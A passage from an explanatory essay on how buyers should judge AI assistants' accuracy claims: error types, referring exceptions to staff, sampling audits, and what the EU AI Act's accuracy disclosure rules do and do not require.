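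An error rate doesn't show how much harm each error does. An assistant that refuses valid refunds and one that pays invalid ones could have the same error rate, so a buyer who cares about the difference should ask for the rate of each kind of error.

### Referring difficult cases to people

A company whose assistant gets 15% of exceptions wrong may decide to send exceptions to its staff, but this works only if the company has a way to recognise them first.

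Out of 10,000 requests, about 100 will be exceptions, and without referral the assistant will get 15 of those wrong. Suppose it recognises 80 of the 100 and refers them to staff. If its errors are spread evenly across the exceptions, 12 of the 15 will be among the referred cases, and 3 wrong decisions will reach customers, assuming the staff make no mistakes.

But the assistant may go wrong because it fails to identify a request as an exception. In the worst case, all 15 errors are among the 20 exceptions it misses. Staff would then handle 80 cases that the assistant would have got right anyway, and customers would still receive all 15 wrong decisions. In both situations, a vendor could truthfully say that the assistant refers 80% of exceptions. A more useful figure is the share of the assistant's *errors* that it refers.

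The second situation is a realistic risk. When ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma patients, it mentioned the dangerous blood result and then discounted it, so a rule that referred only cases the system rated as serious would probably have missed these patients. Agents' confidence ratings don't solve this either, because some recent agents rated their confidence nearly as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

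One remedy is to base some referrals on facts that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a booking system already records whether the airline cancelled a flight, so ordinary software can send requests about cancelled flights to a clerk. This covers only the exceptions that someone anticipated.

The company should also have staff check a random sample of the requests that the assistant did not refer, although this can easily miss rare errors. In the worst case above, there are 15 wrong decisions on exceptions among 9,920 requests, and a random check of 300 would miss all 15 about 63% of the time. A check focused on requests that resemble known exceptions would be more likely to find some of them.

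Referral also affects how a company should report accuracy. An assistant can reach 99% accuracy by answering the easiest half of requests and referring the rest. That may be a good product, but the buyer needs to know what share of requests will be referred to hire enough staff to handle them.

The people who receive the referrals can make mistakes too, particularly if they see the model's answer first. Many of the consultants in the GPT-4 experiment followed the model's wrong analysis of the brand case. A hospital or airline should therefore test the whole arrangement, including the staff, and compare the results when staff see the model's suggestion and when they don't.

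### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require parts of a complete claim for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency. A refund assistant would normally fall outside this category.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

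If these rules had covered Workado's detector, the company would have had to explain that accuracy falls on non-academic text. But the Act sets no minimum percentage. Neither article requires the provider to state a margin of error or the number of test cases, so a buyer will have to ask whether a rate for emergencies comes from four cases or 400.

These duties do not apply yet. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

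### But don't buyers need one number?

A single number helps a purchasing manager who has 30 products to compare and can't study 30 test reports. A long disclosure doesn't protect buyers who don't read it. A single number also makes it harder for a seller to highlight whichever result looks best.

These are good reasons to give each buyer one number, but not to give every buyer the same one. If sellers report results by kind of case, a buyer can use a spreadsheet to calculate the average for their own mix of requests, or the expected loss, and rank 30 products in seconds. Buyers can't do this if sellers report only an average, because the separate rates can't be recovered from it.

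The buyer has to know its own mix of requests, and a small firm may not. It could classify a few hundred past requests by hand, or start with a rough guess and check whether changing it changes the ranking of the products. If one product stays ahead under every plausible mix, the firm doesn't need a more precise estimate.

A hospital with a strict limit, such as one missed stroke in a thousand, should first exclude every product that lacks evidence of meeting the limit, then rank the rest by one number. Such evidence would require about 3,000 stroke cases, so the hospital may find that no product qualifies and that it has to keep a nurse on those calls.
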